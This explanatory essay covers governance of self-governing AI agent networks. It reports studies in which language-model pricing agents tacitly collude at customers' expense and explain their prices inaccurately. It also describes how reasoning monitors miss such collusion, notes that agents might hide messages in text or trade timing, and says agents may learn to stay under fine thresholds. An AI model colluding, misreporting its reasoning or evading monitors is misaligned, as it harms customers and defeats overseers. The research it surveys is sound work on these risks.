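US securities law already gives token projects a reason to avoid control, or at least the appearance of it. A token sale can count as an "investment contract" if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect to profit from others' efforts. The seller must then register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *SEC Issues Crypto Guidance as Congress Considers Market Structure Legislation* traces the importance of decentralisation in this debate to William Hinman's 2018 speech about Ethereum. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) built on that speech in their 2019 guidance.

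In March 2026 the SEC issued an interpretation (Federal Register, 2026) that a "digital commodity" is not itself a security. A digital commodity gets its value from supply and demand and from a working network with no "central party" that oversees participation or distributes rewards. A central party is any person or group with "operational, economic, or voting control". The interpretation calls a network decentralised if it runs autonomously and nobody has that control.

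Including groups improves on asking only whether one person is in charge, since five people with 55% of the votes would count. But someone would still have to prove that the five were acting together, and the definition gives no percentage at which influence becomes control. The definition also seems to allow considerable concentration. The SEC lists Solana's token among its 16 examples, although about 20 validators hold enough stake to stop Solana's blockchain.

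Bittensor's token isn't on the list, but that proves little because the SEC chose tokens on which futures contracts already traded. The three keyholders appear to have operational control, which would make them a central party. Bittensor's lawyers could reply that software distributes the rewards and that the keyholders only approve changes to that software.

Securities law can also stop applying to a token after its first sale, once the seller has done the work it promised or has clearly abandoned it, according to McDermott's *SEC issues groundbreaking interpretation on crypto asset regulation* (2026). The seller can still be liable for fraud. In August the SEC proposed further relief. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes exemptions for small and medium-sized token sales, the smaller of which covers up to $5 million over four years. The proposal also includes a safe harbour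 that would let some projects eventually end their securities-law duties, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions*.

None of this is as secure as a statute, and the SEC has said it may revise its interpretation. Congress has tried to settle the matter with the CLARITY Act, which would set the first general rules for the American crypto industry. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill failed a vote on 15 September. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) gives the tally as 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, and in November Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for it.

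American law rewards networks for lacking common control, mainly by freeing them from duties to investors. This could encourage founders to give up their keys and spread their tokens, as supporters want. It could equally encourage them to keep control through friends and anonymous wallets, which lets them give up less.

A founder who gives up all control of a network no longer has information that investors need, so it makes sense to drop the duty to disclose it. But then even an honest founder can't stop the network's agents if they start defrauding people, a problem securities law wasn't written to solve. The founder could instead give an elected group the power to halt agents, but that group might count as a central party. The SEC could remove this conflict by stating that a narrow emergency power doesn't count as control if its holders can't use it to pay themselves or change the rules.

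## Whether AI agents in these networks collude

When courts can't easily correct a self-governing network, its users depend more on competition. An agent that overcharges should lose customers to cheaper ones, and honest validators should outvote one that inflates an ally's scores. This protection fails if the agents collude. Colluding agents coordinate at others' expense when they should compete or check one another, and they can do so without exchanging messages.

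Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets in which language models set prices or quantities. The agents often charge more than the competitive price, but it is much less clear that they enforce high prices on one another, as members of a human cartel do.

### Collusion, conflict and miscoordination

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Suppose three agents on a network are writing a financial report together. If two of them collect the same company filings and nobody checks the figures, they have miscoordinated, because they failed to produce a good report, a goal all three shared. If two agents bid against each other for the same graphics processors until neither job makes a profit, they are in conflict. If two agents that rent out processors both keep their prices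 at twice the cost, they are colluding at their customers' expense.

Miscoordination and collusion need different remedies. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci et al., 2026) argues that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, since the agents themselves benefit from coordinating well. Colluding agents already benefit from what they are doing, so they lack that incentive to change, and better communication might even help them collude.

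### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two agents sell the same kind of service and each sets its price once a day. If both charge a high price, each earns $10 a day. If they compete, each earns $6. If one keeps its price high and the other undercuts it, the cheaper agent takes most of the customers and earns $15.

If the two agents met only once, each would do better by undercutting the other. But they meet every day, so each can follow a rule: charge the high price until the other agent undercuts it, then charge the competitive price forever. An agent that undercuts the other gains $5 that day and loses $4 on every later day.

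Whether this is worthwhile depends on the agent's discount factor, $\delta$, which is the value it puts today on a dollar of profit tomorrow. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 treats that dollar as worth 90 cents. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\ge 15+\frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 5/9$, or about 0.56. In general, with $\pi_D$ for the profit from undercutting, $\pi_C$ for the profit when both keep prices high and $\pi_N$ for the competitive profit, the condition is

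$$\delta\ge\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}$$

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove this for a market with two sellers if both are patient enough. They also show that the sellers need more patience to maintain a higher price, because it makes undercutting more tempting.

More sellers make collusion harder. If $n$ sellers offer identical products, each gets $1/n$ of the total profit while prices are high. A seller that charges slightly less takes the total profit for a day, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Collusion can therefore last only if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least $1-1/n$, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

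A lack of patience can't by itself explain why sellers in most markets don't collude. A company that discounts future profits at 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, and by the formula more than 3,000 such sellers could keep prices high. In practice, that many sellers would have trouble settling on a price without talking, and noticing when somebody undercut it. The formula gives the conditions under which high prices could last, but not whether sellers will reach them.

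Keppo and colleagues extend the model to sellers who sometimes fail to notice. If a seller detects an undercut with probability $\rho$, its rival needs a discount factor of at least

$$\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_C+\rho(\pi_C-\pi_N)}$$

In the example, this value is 0.56 if the seller always notices, 0.71 if it notices half the time and 0.93 if it notices one time in ten. Anything that makes prices easier to watch therefore makes collusion easier to sustain.

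### Language models as sellers

Economists had already found that simpler learning programs could arrive at high prices on their own. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether language models would also arrive at high prices, but without these drawbacks. They told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and let them keep notes between rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Small changes in the wording of the instructions raised or lowered prices, and the agents expressed concern about price wars in their notes.

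Most later studies use the same simulated market. Each unit costs a seller $1. Customers prefer lower prices but don't all choose the cheapest seller, and some buy nothing if all the prices are high. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximize their combined profit, is about $1.92. The agents aren't given either price.

Keppo and colleagues used this market to test whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter model released by DeepSeek. In each round an agent saw its own past prices, sales and profits, usually its rival's past prices, and the plan it had written the round before. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each row of the table shows the average of ten runs.

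| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | $1.62 | 10% |
| An agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a model less than half the size | $1.78 | 21% |

The agents' instructions set their discount factor at either 0.95, which made them patient, or 0, which made them short-sighted. Two short-sighted agents charged $1.47, exactly as the theory predicts.

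Unequal information had the largest effect. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own price at $1.60 and didn't respond to the rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival noticed that it was getting no reaction and settled at $1.55. Hammond and colleagues list unequal information among their seven risk factors for groups of agents, but here it helped customers.

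A difference in model size did little to prevent collusion. The agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but the larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Pairing a language model with an older learning program was more effective. Their prices never settled, and the lower of the two ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five runs each. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Unequal patience still reduced this markup to 36%, and unequal data reduced it to 42%, but customers paid far more than they did with the DeepSeek model. The two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price, and would have earned more by charging less, which looks more like poor judgement of the market than skilful collusion.

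### Adding sellers and mixing models

Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five patient agents, respectively. These percentages understate the markup because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. For the same market, Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, calculate a competitive price of $1.37 with three sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates $1.33 with four, and the same demand formula gives about $1.31 with five.

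| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase | Competitive price for that many sellers | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Competition still helped customers once there were four or five sellers, but much less than the reported figures suggest. Three sellers were worse than two because they reached the full monopoly price for a market of that size. The five agents never settled on a price, and their $1.51 figure is an average of the lowest price in the last round, so most of them probably charged more.

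Lee tested whether sellers collude less when they use models from different companies. He took the cheapest current model from each of four providers, set its reasoning to the minimum, and ran four-seller markets with 11 combinations of the models, each for 20 runs of 200 rounds. He measured the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured. Four Claude agents captured 79% of it, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

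Mixing the models made no reliable difference to collusion on average. Only the market with one agent from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with a high price and the others followed, then charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A regulator who fined the agent that raised its price first would therefore often miss the ones that gained the most.

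Lee's market also shows why four sellers can keep prices high. An agent that cuts its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the others keep theirs unchanged raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. If the others then compete, it earns 0.08 a round. A discount factor of 0.54 is enough to make that cut unprofitable, by the patience formula. Four sellers of identical products would need 0.75. Customers who are loyal to particular sellers make undercutting less rewarding and collusion easier.

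Lee's results seem to contradict those of Keppo and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. Collusion weakened when sellers had different goals, different data or entirely different kinds of software. Language models from competing companies can have the same goals, the same data and the same kind of software.

### Is anyone enforcing the high prices?

A price can stay high because each seller fears retaliation, or because the sellers have misjudged the market and never tried a lower one. Customers pay the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A single new seller can undercut the rest and keep the profit if nobody retaliates, but if the others do, it may face a price war and leave.

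*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) introduces a test that separates these cases. They pause a simulated market, copy it, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round. Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and the test forces one down to $1.63. If the other also drops to $1.63 in the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, it must have been responding to the cut.

They applied the test to small models that they had trained with reinforcement learning to earn as much profit as possible. What a model learned depended on its opponent in training:

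- Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed amount to their costs and ignore the other seller. Their prices were close to competitive.
- Models that trained against an opponent that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but didn't respond when someone undercut them.
- Models that trained against an opponent that often undercut them learned to match its cuts.

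Tran and Yu then paired each model with a copy of itself. The models that ignored price cuts and the models that matched them both charged about twice their costs and made the same profit, so an observer who saw only prices could not have told them apart. Only the matching models made cheating unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs. Even then, a seller could usually gain from a cut of 5% or less.

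Enforcement was also rare among models without this training. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In Lee's markets, once prices had settled, Gemini responded to about one in five new undercuts. When undercutting is so rarely punished, a determined competitor may easily bring high prices down.

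This could change as models improve. More reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, didn't punish cuts at the same high reasoning setting. But Tran and Yu didn't test other companies' leading models, and the models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters. They warn against reading their results as evidence that real trading agents are safe.

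Another reason not to assume that a high price means collusion is that language models can evidently miss the competitive price in either direction without colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which buyers and sellers post offers until they find a match. The competitive price was $2.00. By the fifth round, the typical deviation from it was 3.5% among the original human traders, about 12% among agents running on GPT-5.4 mini and 28% among agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini agents traded at $2.24 on average, and agents running on the full GPT-5.4 traded at $1.82.

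### Why reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a network could in principle search that text for plans to collude. Lee and Park tested this on nine models in markets with two and three sellers. They compared the reasons each agent gave for its prices with a statistical analysis of what its prices responded to.

The most collusive model wrote openly about cooperating but explained its prices inaccurately. With three sellers, GPT-5 explained its prices more accurately than any other model and still charged more than the competitive price, so a monitor that trusted agents with accurate reasoning would have missed its collusion.

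Monitors can also accuse agents wrongly if they flag every mention of a price war, because many agents that mention one never start one. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and open-weight models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 ever retaliated.

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI trading agents and concluded that an agent's explanation should be checked against records the agent can't change. They found no study that documented coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, so nobody knows how common such coordination is. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary text or in the timing and size of their trades, which would make collusion even harder to detect.

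### What this suggests about networks

Nobody has repeated these experiments on a live self-governing network, so we can only infer what would happen on one. The results apply best to networks where agents set their own prices, such as a market for renting out graphics processors, and less well to Bittensor, where miners' pay depends on validators' scores.

Open entry should make collusion harder, because hundreds of sellers with different goals, data and software would find it difficult to coordinate. But competition depends on the number of independent owners, which often can't be determined in these networks. If five people run 20 agents each, the market has five competitors, however many wallets the blockchain records. An owner can also stop their own agents from competing without tacit collusion, by giving them all the same price.

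Sharing a base model may make collusion easier, because agents that read the same price history in the same way can predict one another better. The evidence for this is mixed. Lee found large differences between providers, so a network that standardised on one model could end up with agents that collude a lot or hardly at all. Shared instructions may matter more. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two agents the same strategic advice and had another language model rewrite it after each batch of simulated markets. After three rewrites, the agents' prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The advice also worked in markets the agents hadn't seen. Their total profit barely changed, so the main effect was to make collusion more stable. Members of a network could easily end up with the same advice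 by copying whatever earned others the most.

The public ledger is the strongest reason for concern. Supporters value it because anyone can check what happened, but sellers can also use it to check whether a rival has undercut them. A ledger that shows everyone every price recreates the equal-data condition in which the DeepSeek agents charged 22% too much.

A network could publish prices only after a delay. In the earlier example, if an agent can undercut for $k$ days before the other finds out, collusion requires

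$$\delta^k\ge\frac{5}{9}$$

Publishing prices five days late raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.56 to 0.89. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because a seller that suddenly loses customers can guess that a rival has cut its price. A delay would also keep buyers and watchdogs from comparing current prices. Keppo and colleagues hid prices from only one of their two agents, so they didn't test a market in which neither agent could see the other's prices.

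### Votes and scores are a different game

The agents in these experiments could choose a price, a quantity or a trade, but they had none of the powers that determine who controls a network: voting, locking up stake, scoring one another's work and rewriting the rules.

Validators could collude on scores in some of the same ways that sellers collude on prices. Suppose two validators each hold 30% of the stake and each also owns a miner. If both give the two miners top marks, their combined 60% decides the scores. If one stops, the other can stop the next day, much as a seller responds to a rival's price cut. The patience formula would apply, but nobody has measured the profits that go into it or tested whether language models would find this arrangement. Validators who copy one another's scores can also produce a lopsided result without colluding.

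Collusion on votes may be more dangerous than collusion on prices, because a group might need to succeed only once. Colluding sellers have to keep their prices high every day, and any one of them can end the scheme by charging less. Agents with 51% of the votes could pass a single rule that gives them a larger share of new tokens, and they wouldn't need to cooperate again. Newcomers could undercut an expensive seller, but they couldn't outvote an established majority without buying a lot of stake.

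The experiments therefore can't show whether agents would form a majority coalition. They also leave out whoever controls the software. On a network like Bittensor, three keyholders can approve changes without a vote, so an upgrade could take away the agents' gains however well they colluded.

### Public rules with automatic penalties

*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests whether enforcement can stop collusion. Its simulated market has two firms and two products. Each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each dominates one product and limits its output. The experiment used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in six pairings and ran each of three conditions 90 times.

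| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Public rules with automatic penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Under the third condition, a public file lists every offence and penalty. One program looks for suspicious patterns, such as a firm dominating a product, and another applies the penalties. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and can eventually be suspended from the market for several rounds. It can also earn credits that reduce its fines. As with AgentCity's deposits, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. The programs issued 427 fines over the 90 runs but suspended a firm only 12 times.

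The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it, averaging 3.60 instead of 2.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, while pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents colluded less. Yet Keppo and colleagues found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices of patient GPT-5 Mini agents from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Because the same model responded in opposite ways to different wording in a different market, depending on such instructions would be unwise. A network would also have no easy way to check that owners had left them in place.

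The result for enforced rules is much stronger, but the detector flags concentrated, specialised production, and the experiment measures collusion by the same two features. The agents may partly have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines rather than to stop colluding. Their total profit fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, but the fines account for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and they tested only two firms at a time.

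### Who would run the enforcement

In the experiment, the researchers acted as the operator and had three advantages that a self-governing network lacks. They knew every firm's costs, set the thresholds using theoretical benchmarks, and ran a market that no firm could re-enter under a new name.

The detector follows fixed rules and uses public data, so a smart contract could routinely run something like it and take fines from agents' deposits. But someone has to choose the thresholds and revise them when agents learn to stay just below them. A threshold that is too strict would also punish an honest seller that dominates sales of a product because it makes that product well.

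If token holders vote on the thresholds, large sellers may help set their own fines. If a committee decides, it could use the penalties against its competitors, as could the overseers of a bounded agent market. Buyers have the best reason to want low prices, so a network could give them the final say over penalties. It would then need a way to check identities, to stop sellers from posing as buyers and suspended agents from returning with new wallets.

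A competition authority could read the same public ledger without holding any tokens. But competition law targets agreements between people, and Tran and Yu note that it may not cover agents that never made an agreement. Even if legislators changed the law, the authority would have to find the agents' owners, and the owners would have to be able to change what their agents do.

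## Whether early design choices become permanent

People usually write a network's rules on pay, voting and collusion while it has few members, and those rules can strongly affect who benefits later. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) placed the same AI agents, with the same costs and values, in five kinds of market. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they sent sealed offers to a central clearing system, but 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The market had only four buyers and four sellers, but a side that gained this much from a rule would have good reason to defend it.

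An early choice is locked in if it has become too difficult or impossible to reverse. This can happen because the first owners keep their tokens, nobody can amend the code, incumbents can veto new rules, or so many people have built on a standard that nobody wants to abandon it alone.

### Tokens, code and vetoes

A large initial allocation lasts longest if the network pays new tokens to stakers, since a founder who stakes everything keeps or increases their share. It shrinks if the network pays them for work instead. Suppose founders start with 30% of the tokens and never sell, while the supply grows by 5% a year and all the new tokens go to other people. After ten years the founders have $0.30/1.05^{10}$, or about 18%. Their share takes 23 years to fall below 10%, and their share of the votes is largest in the early years, when the network is still setting most of its rules.

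When nobody can amend code, mistakes stay in it, and it can keep running after its developers are prosecuted, as Tornado Cash's contracts did. Fortune (2016) reported that nobody had the authority to return the money stolen that year from The DAO, on Ethereum, so a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. But the people who run a blockchain can agree to change its records, so the contracts on it are not necessarily permanent.

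A veto over rule changes can also be used to preserve the veto. If every rule change needs two-thirds of the votes, including a change to the two-thirds rule, a holder with 34% can block them all. That holder can't pass changes alone, but doesn't need to if the present rules suit them.

On Cardano, a blockchain that relies on staking, stake pool operators vote on constitutional changes alongside representatives chosen by token holders. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that about 20 pools controlled 51% of the stake in 2025 and warns that a coalition with more than 49% could block proposals indefinitely. Much of that stake belongs to people who delegated it and could move it elsewhere, so such a coalition would keep its veto only as long as they didn't notice or didn't object.

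### Standards that others build on

The economist Brian Arthur explained how standards become locked in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Everyone has a favourite, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose developers choose between two formats, A and B, for describing jobs to AI agents. Half of them value A at 10 points and B at 6, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 6. Each existing user of a format adds one point to its value. A developer who prefers B compares

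$$10+n_B \quad\text{with}\quad 6+n_A$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of existing users. Once A leads by five users, even this developer chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later. If developers arrive in random order, one format gets such a lead after 25 arrivals on average, and which one wins is pure luck.

Once 1,000 developers use A and 10 use B, a newcomer who prefers B would give up 986 points by choosing it. Nearly half of A's users would have to switch together before B could attract newcomers again. The same would hold even if B turned out to be safer, because each developer considers only their own benefit. The model leaves out software that translates between formats, which would let people use B without losing contact with A's users. A cheap translator can therefore prevent this kind of lock-in without anybody having to switch.

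### How Ethereum split

Members who can't change a network can sometimes fork it. Ethereum, for example, split over whether to edit its records to reverse the theft of more than 3.6 million ether, its currency, from The DAO. Opponents argued that "code is law" and that the hacker had only done what the contract allowed.

Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that no single entity could decide whether to return the money. About five days before the change, he announced that a vote weighted by ether holdings would set the default in Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, and that users could choose the other option. More than 85% of the votes favoured returning the money, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*. Several groups therefore shared the decision. Developers wrote the change and lobbied for it, the few ether holders who voted set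 the default, and miners chose which version to run.

*Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported on the day of the change that about 85% of miners had adopted the new records. The software moved about 12 million ether, including what Robin Hood had rescued, into a contract from which investors could withdraw it.

Anyone who disagreed with the fork could stay on the old blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who held ether before the split had coins on both blockchains. The dissenters therefore kept their balances, the code and the whole history, but lost the name, the foundation's support and most of the miners.

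Kiffer, Levin and Mislove, in *Stick a fork in it*, found that Ethereum Classic lost about 90% of its computers immediately. New entries, which normally took 14 seconds, took more than 20 minutes on average at the worst point. The usual speed returned within two days, because the software makes mining easier when there are fewer miners. For most of the next nine months, Ethereum had roughly ten times as much mining power as Ethereum Classic but only about 2.5 times as many transactions.

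The dissenters refused the change for themselves but couldn't stop it for anyone else. *A Systematic Literature Review on Blockchain Governance* (2021) describes this kind of fork as a means of veto, which overstates what they achieved.

### How Steem's members left

The Steem dispute began with the network's first allocation, when Steemit, the company behind Steem, mined a large stake before most people joined. Brave New Coin's *Steemit takes control as exchanges reject a hostile takeover* quotes a member who said the company had agreed to use the stake for Steem's development and never to vote with it. The software did not enforce that agreement.

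In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of Tron, a rival blockchain to Steem, bought Steemit. The purchase gave him about 30% of all Steem tokens, according to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024). Steem's token holders elect 20 operators, known as witnesses, who control its software. Ten days after the sale became public, the network adopted software that stopped Sun from voting with the tokens he had acquired.

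On 2 March, the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex used their customers' deposited tokens to add more than 42 million units of voting power, The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported. Sun used those votes to install 20 witnesses of his own. Huobi and Binance soon withdrew their votes and denied taking bribes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Some Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer.

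Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover* reports that leading developers and members announced a fork called Hive on 17 March, with the support of the same two exchanges. The fork copied Steem's accounts, posts and most of its balances but left out the stake that Sun had bought. Most other holders received matching coins on Hive and could leave Steem without giving up their old ones.

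Hive undid the first allocation immediately, which members could hardly have done on Steem while Sun's witnesses ran it. Leading developers and large exchanges also supported Hive from the beginning, whereas Ethereum's foundation had backed the version that the dissenters rejected. But Hive's founders had to decide whose tokens to leave out, so a small group used the same kind of power over other people's holdings that it had objected to in Sun.

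### What is harder to take from an AI network

Both groups of dissenters could copy a cryptocurrency's main asset, its record of who owns what. An AI network also needs computing power, trained weights, users, and agents with good reputations.

A person can own coins on two blockchains, but a graphics processor can't serve two networks at full speed, so computing power is hard to divide. If an organisation has leased 1,000 chips for the network, the lease stays with that organisation, whichever side it supports. A small fork may also be unable to run the model. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 need at least 28 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. If the owners of 20 cards leave a network of 200, they can't load the model, although a tenth of the miners could keep Ethereum Classic running. They could fit the model on 14 cards by compressing it to half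 a byte per parameter, but it would probably give worse answers.

Participants can easily take the trained weights with them if each holds a full copy, as Covenant-72B's did. Long's design would make this nearly impossible. Whether members can take the weights may be the most important early choice in designing an AI network, because it determines how easily they can escape all the other early choices.

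Users may have accounts on both sides of a fork, but they tend to go where the website, the app and the other users are. Dissenters can copy an agent's ratings from a public blockchain, but customers also have to trust the new network's future ratings. An agent could cheat people on one network and keep a clean record on the other. Users and computing power are probably the hardest assets for dissenters to take with them, because users and computer owners have to decide to move.

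### Conventions among language models

AI agents can also settle on habits that nobody chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances* (2025). In each round, two of the 24 agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent remembered the last five rounds it had played but didn't know it belonged to a group.

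Whole groups still agreed on one letter. Groups using three of the four language models tested reached agreement within about 15 population-wide rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed. Groups kept their conventions indefinitely unless someone interfered.

Testing the agents one at a time didn't reliably predict which letter would win. In one two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference between Q and M on their first turn, so a network that tested each agent separately would have missed the bias that emerged later. An agent that matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, and one that failed nearly always switched. But agents with mixed experiences leaned towards M, so by the third turn they chose it about 56% of the time, and later games strengthened the preference.

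Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The lowest figure came from a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, where one such agent was enough, and the highest came from Llama 2. An attacker could therefore easily overturn some conventions that look permanent, while others can survive even when a majority of the group acts against them.

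Critics objected that the models might be repeating patterns from research in their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that this concern doesn't rule out studying how groups of models behave. For a network, why the models behave this way matters less than whether its own agents do the same. A greater weakness of this research is that changing a letter breaks nothing, whereas changing a payment format might break thousands of programs, so real standards may be much harder to dislodge than these conventions.

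### Early accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined the forum's first 12 days and divided the accounts that posted into quarters by order of arrival. Accounts in the earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes, and those in the latest averaged 1.9. Much of this difference is due to a few hugely popular accounts, but the medians were also far apart, at 21 and 1.

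Late accounts had less time to collect votes, and Price and colleagues didn't correct for this. They also note that the platform may have promoted early accounts and more skilled people may have run them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found less extreme inequality in replies, with the top 10% of agents receiving nearly half of them.

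Moltbook is weak evidence about self-governing networks because one company ran it and could change what users saw. People also wrote the agents' instructions, and the site had no reliable way to check whether a person was posting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers could trace Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each.

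Much of the activity also involved little social interaction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that in the first three and a half days, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others and 93.5% of comments got no reply. The studies show that attention can become very unequal within days, but they are far too short to show whether the early leaders stayed ahead.

### Habits that nobody has the authority to change

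In an August 2026 framework written for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations govern together, and open environments, where agents meet without any common authority. They warn that informal habits can become established in open environments and outlast the agents that started them. A manager can ban a harmful habit that spreads within a company, but nobody has the standing to ban one for everyone in an open environment.

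For example, agents could start using a shorthand because it saves money. New agents would learn it to trade with the old ones, and eventually auditors might be unable to read the messages. Each owner could tell their agents to use plain English, but those agents would lose business. Arthur's model applies here too, but part of the harm falls on people outside the market.

The agents' infrastructure can preserve an advantage in the same way. If customers prefer agents with many good ratings, those agents get more work and collect more ratings. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate capture" for cases where some agents gain lasting influence over the systems that all of them rely on. They suggest ceilings, redistribution or resets as possible remedies. These would be easier to apply to ratings, which the infrastructure records, than to market prices.

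Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. But agents are already building some of it. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on servers that supply tools to agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

### Goals that could last for millions of years

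Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI systems could keep exact copies of its original goals in many places and correct copying errors. If a system's goals drifted as it learned, the institution could restart an earlier version and ask it to judge new decisions. It could also let several copies vote. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of making a particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a majority makes it only about once in 100,000 decisions. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the institution would have to give them different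 experiences or designs.

The argument has demanding conditions. AI has to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, and its builders have to know how to give it the intended goals. The institution also has to survive its enemies, so Finnveden and colleagues assume it has unchallenged economic and military power, for instance because most major powers agreed to create it. They claim such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

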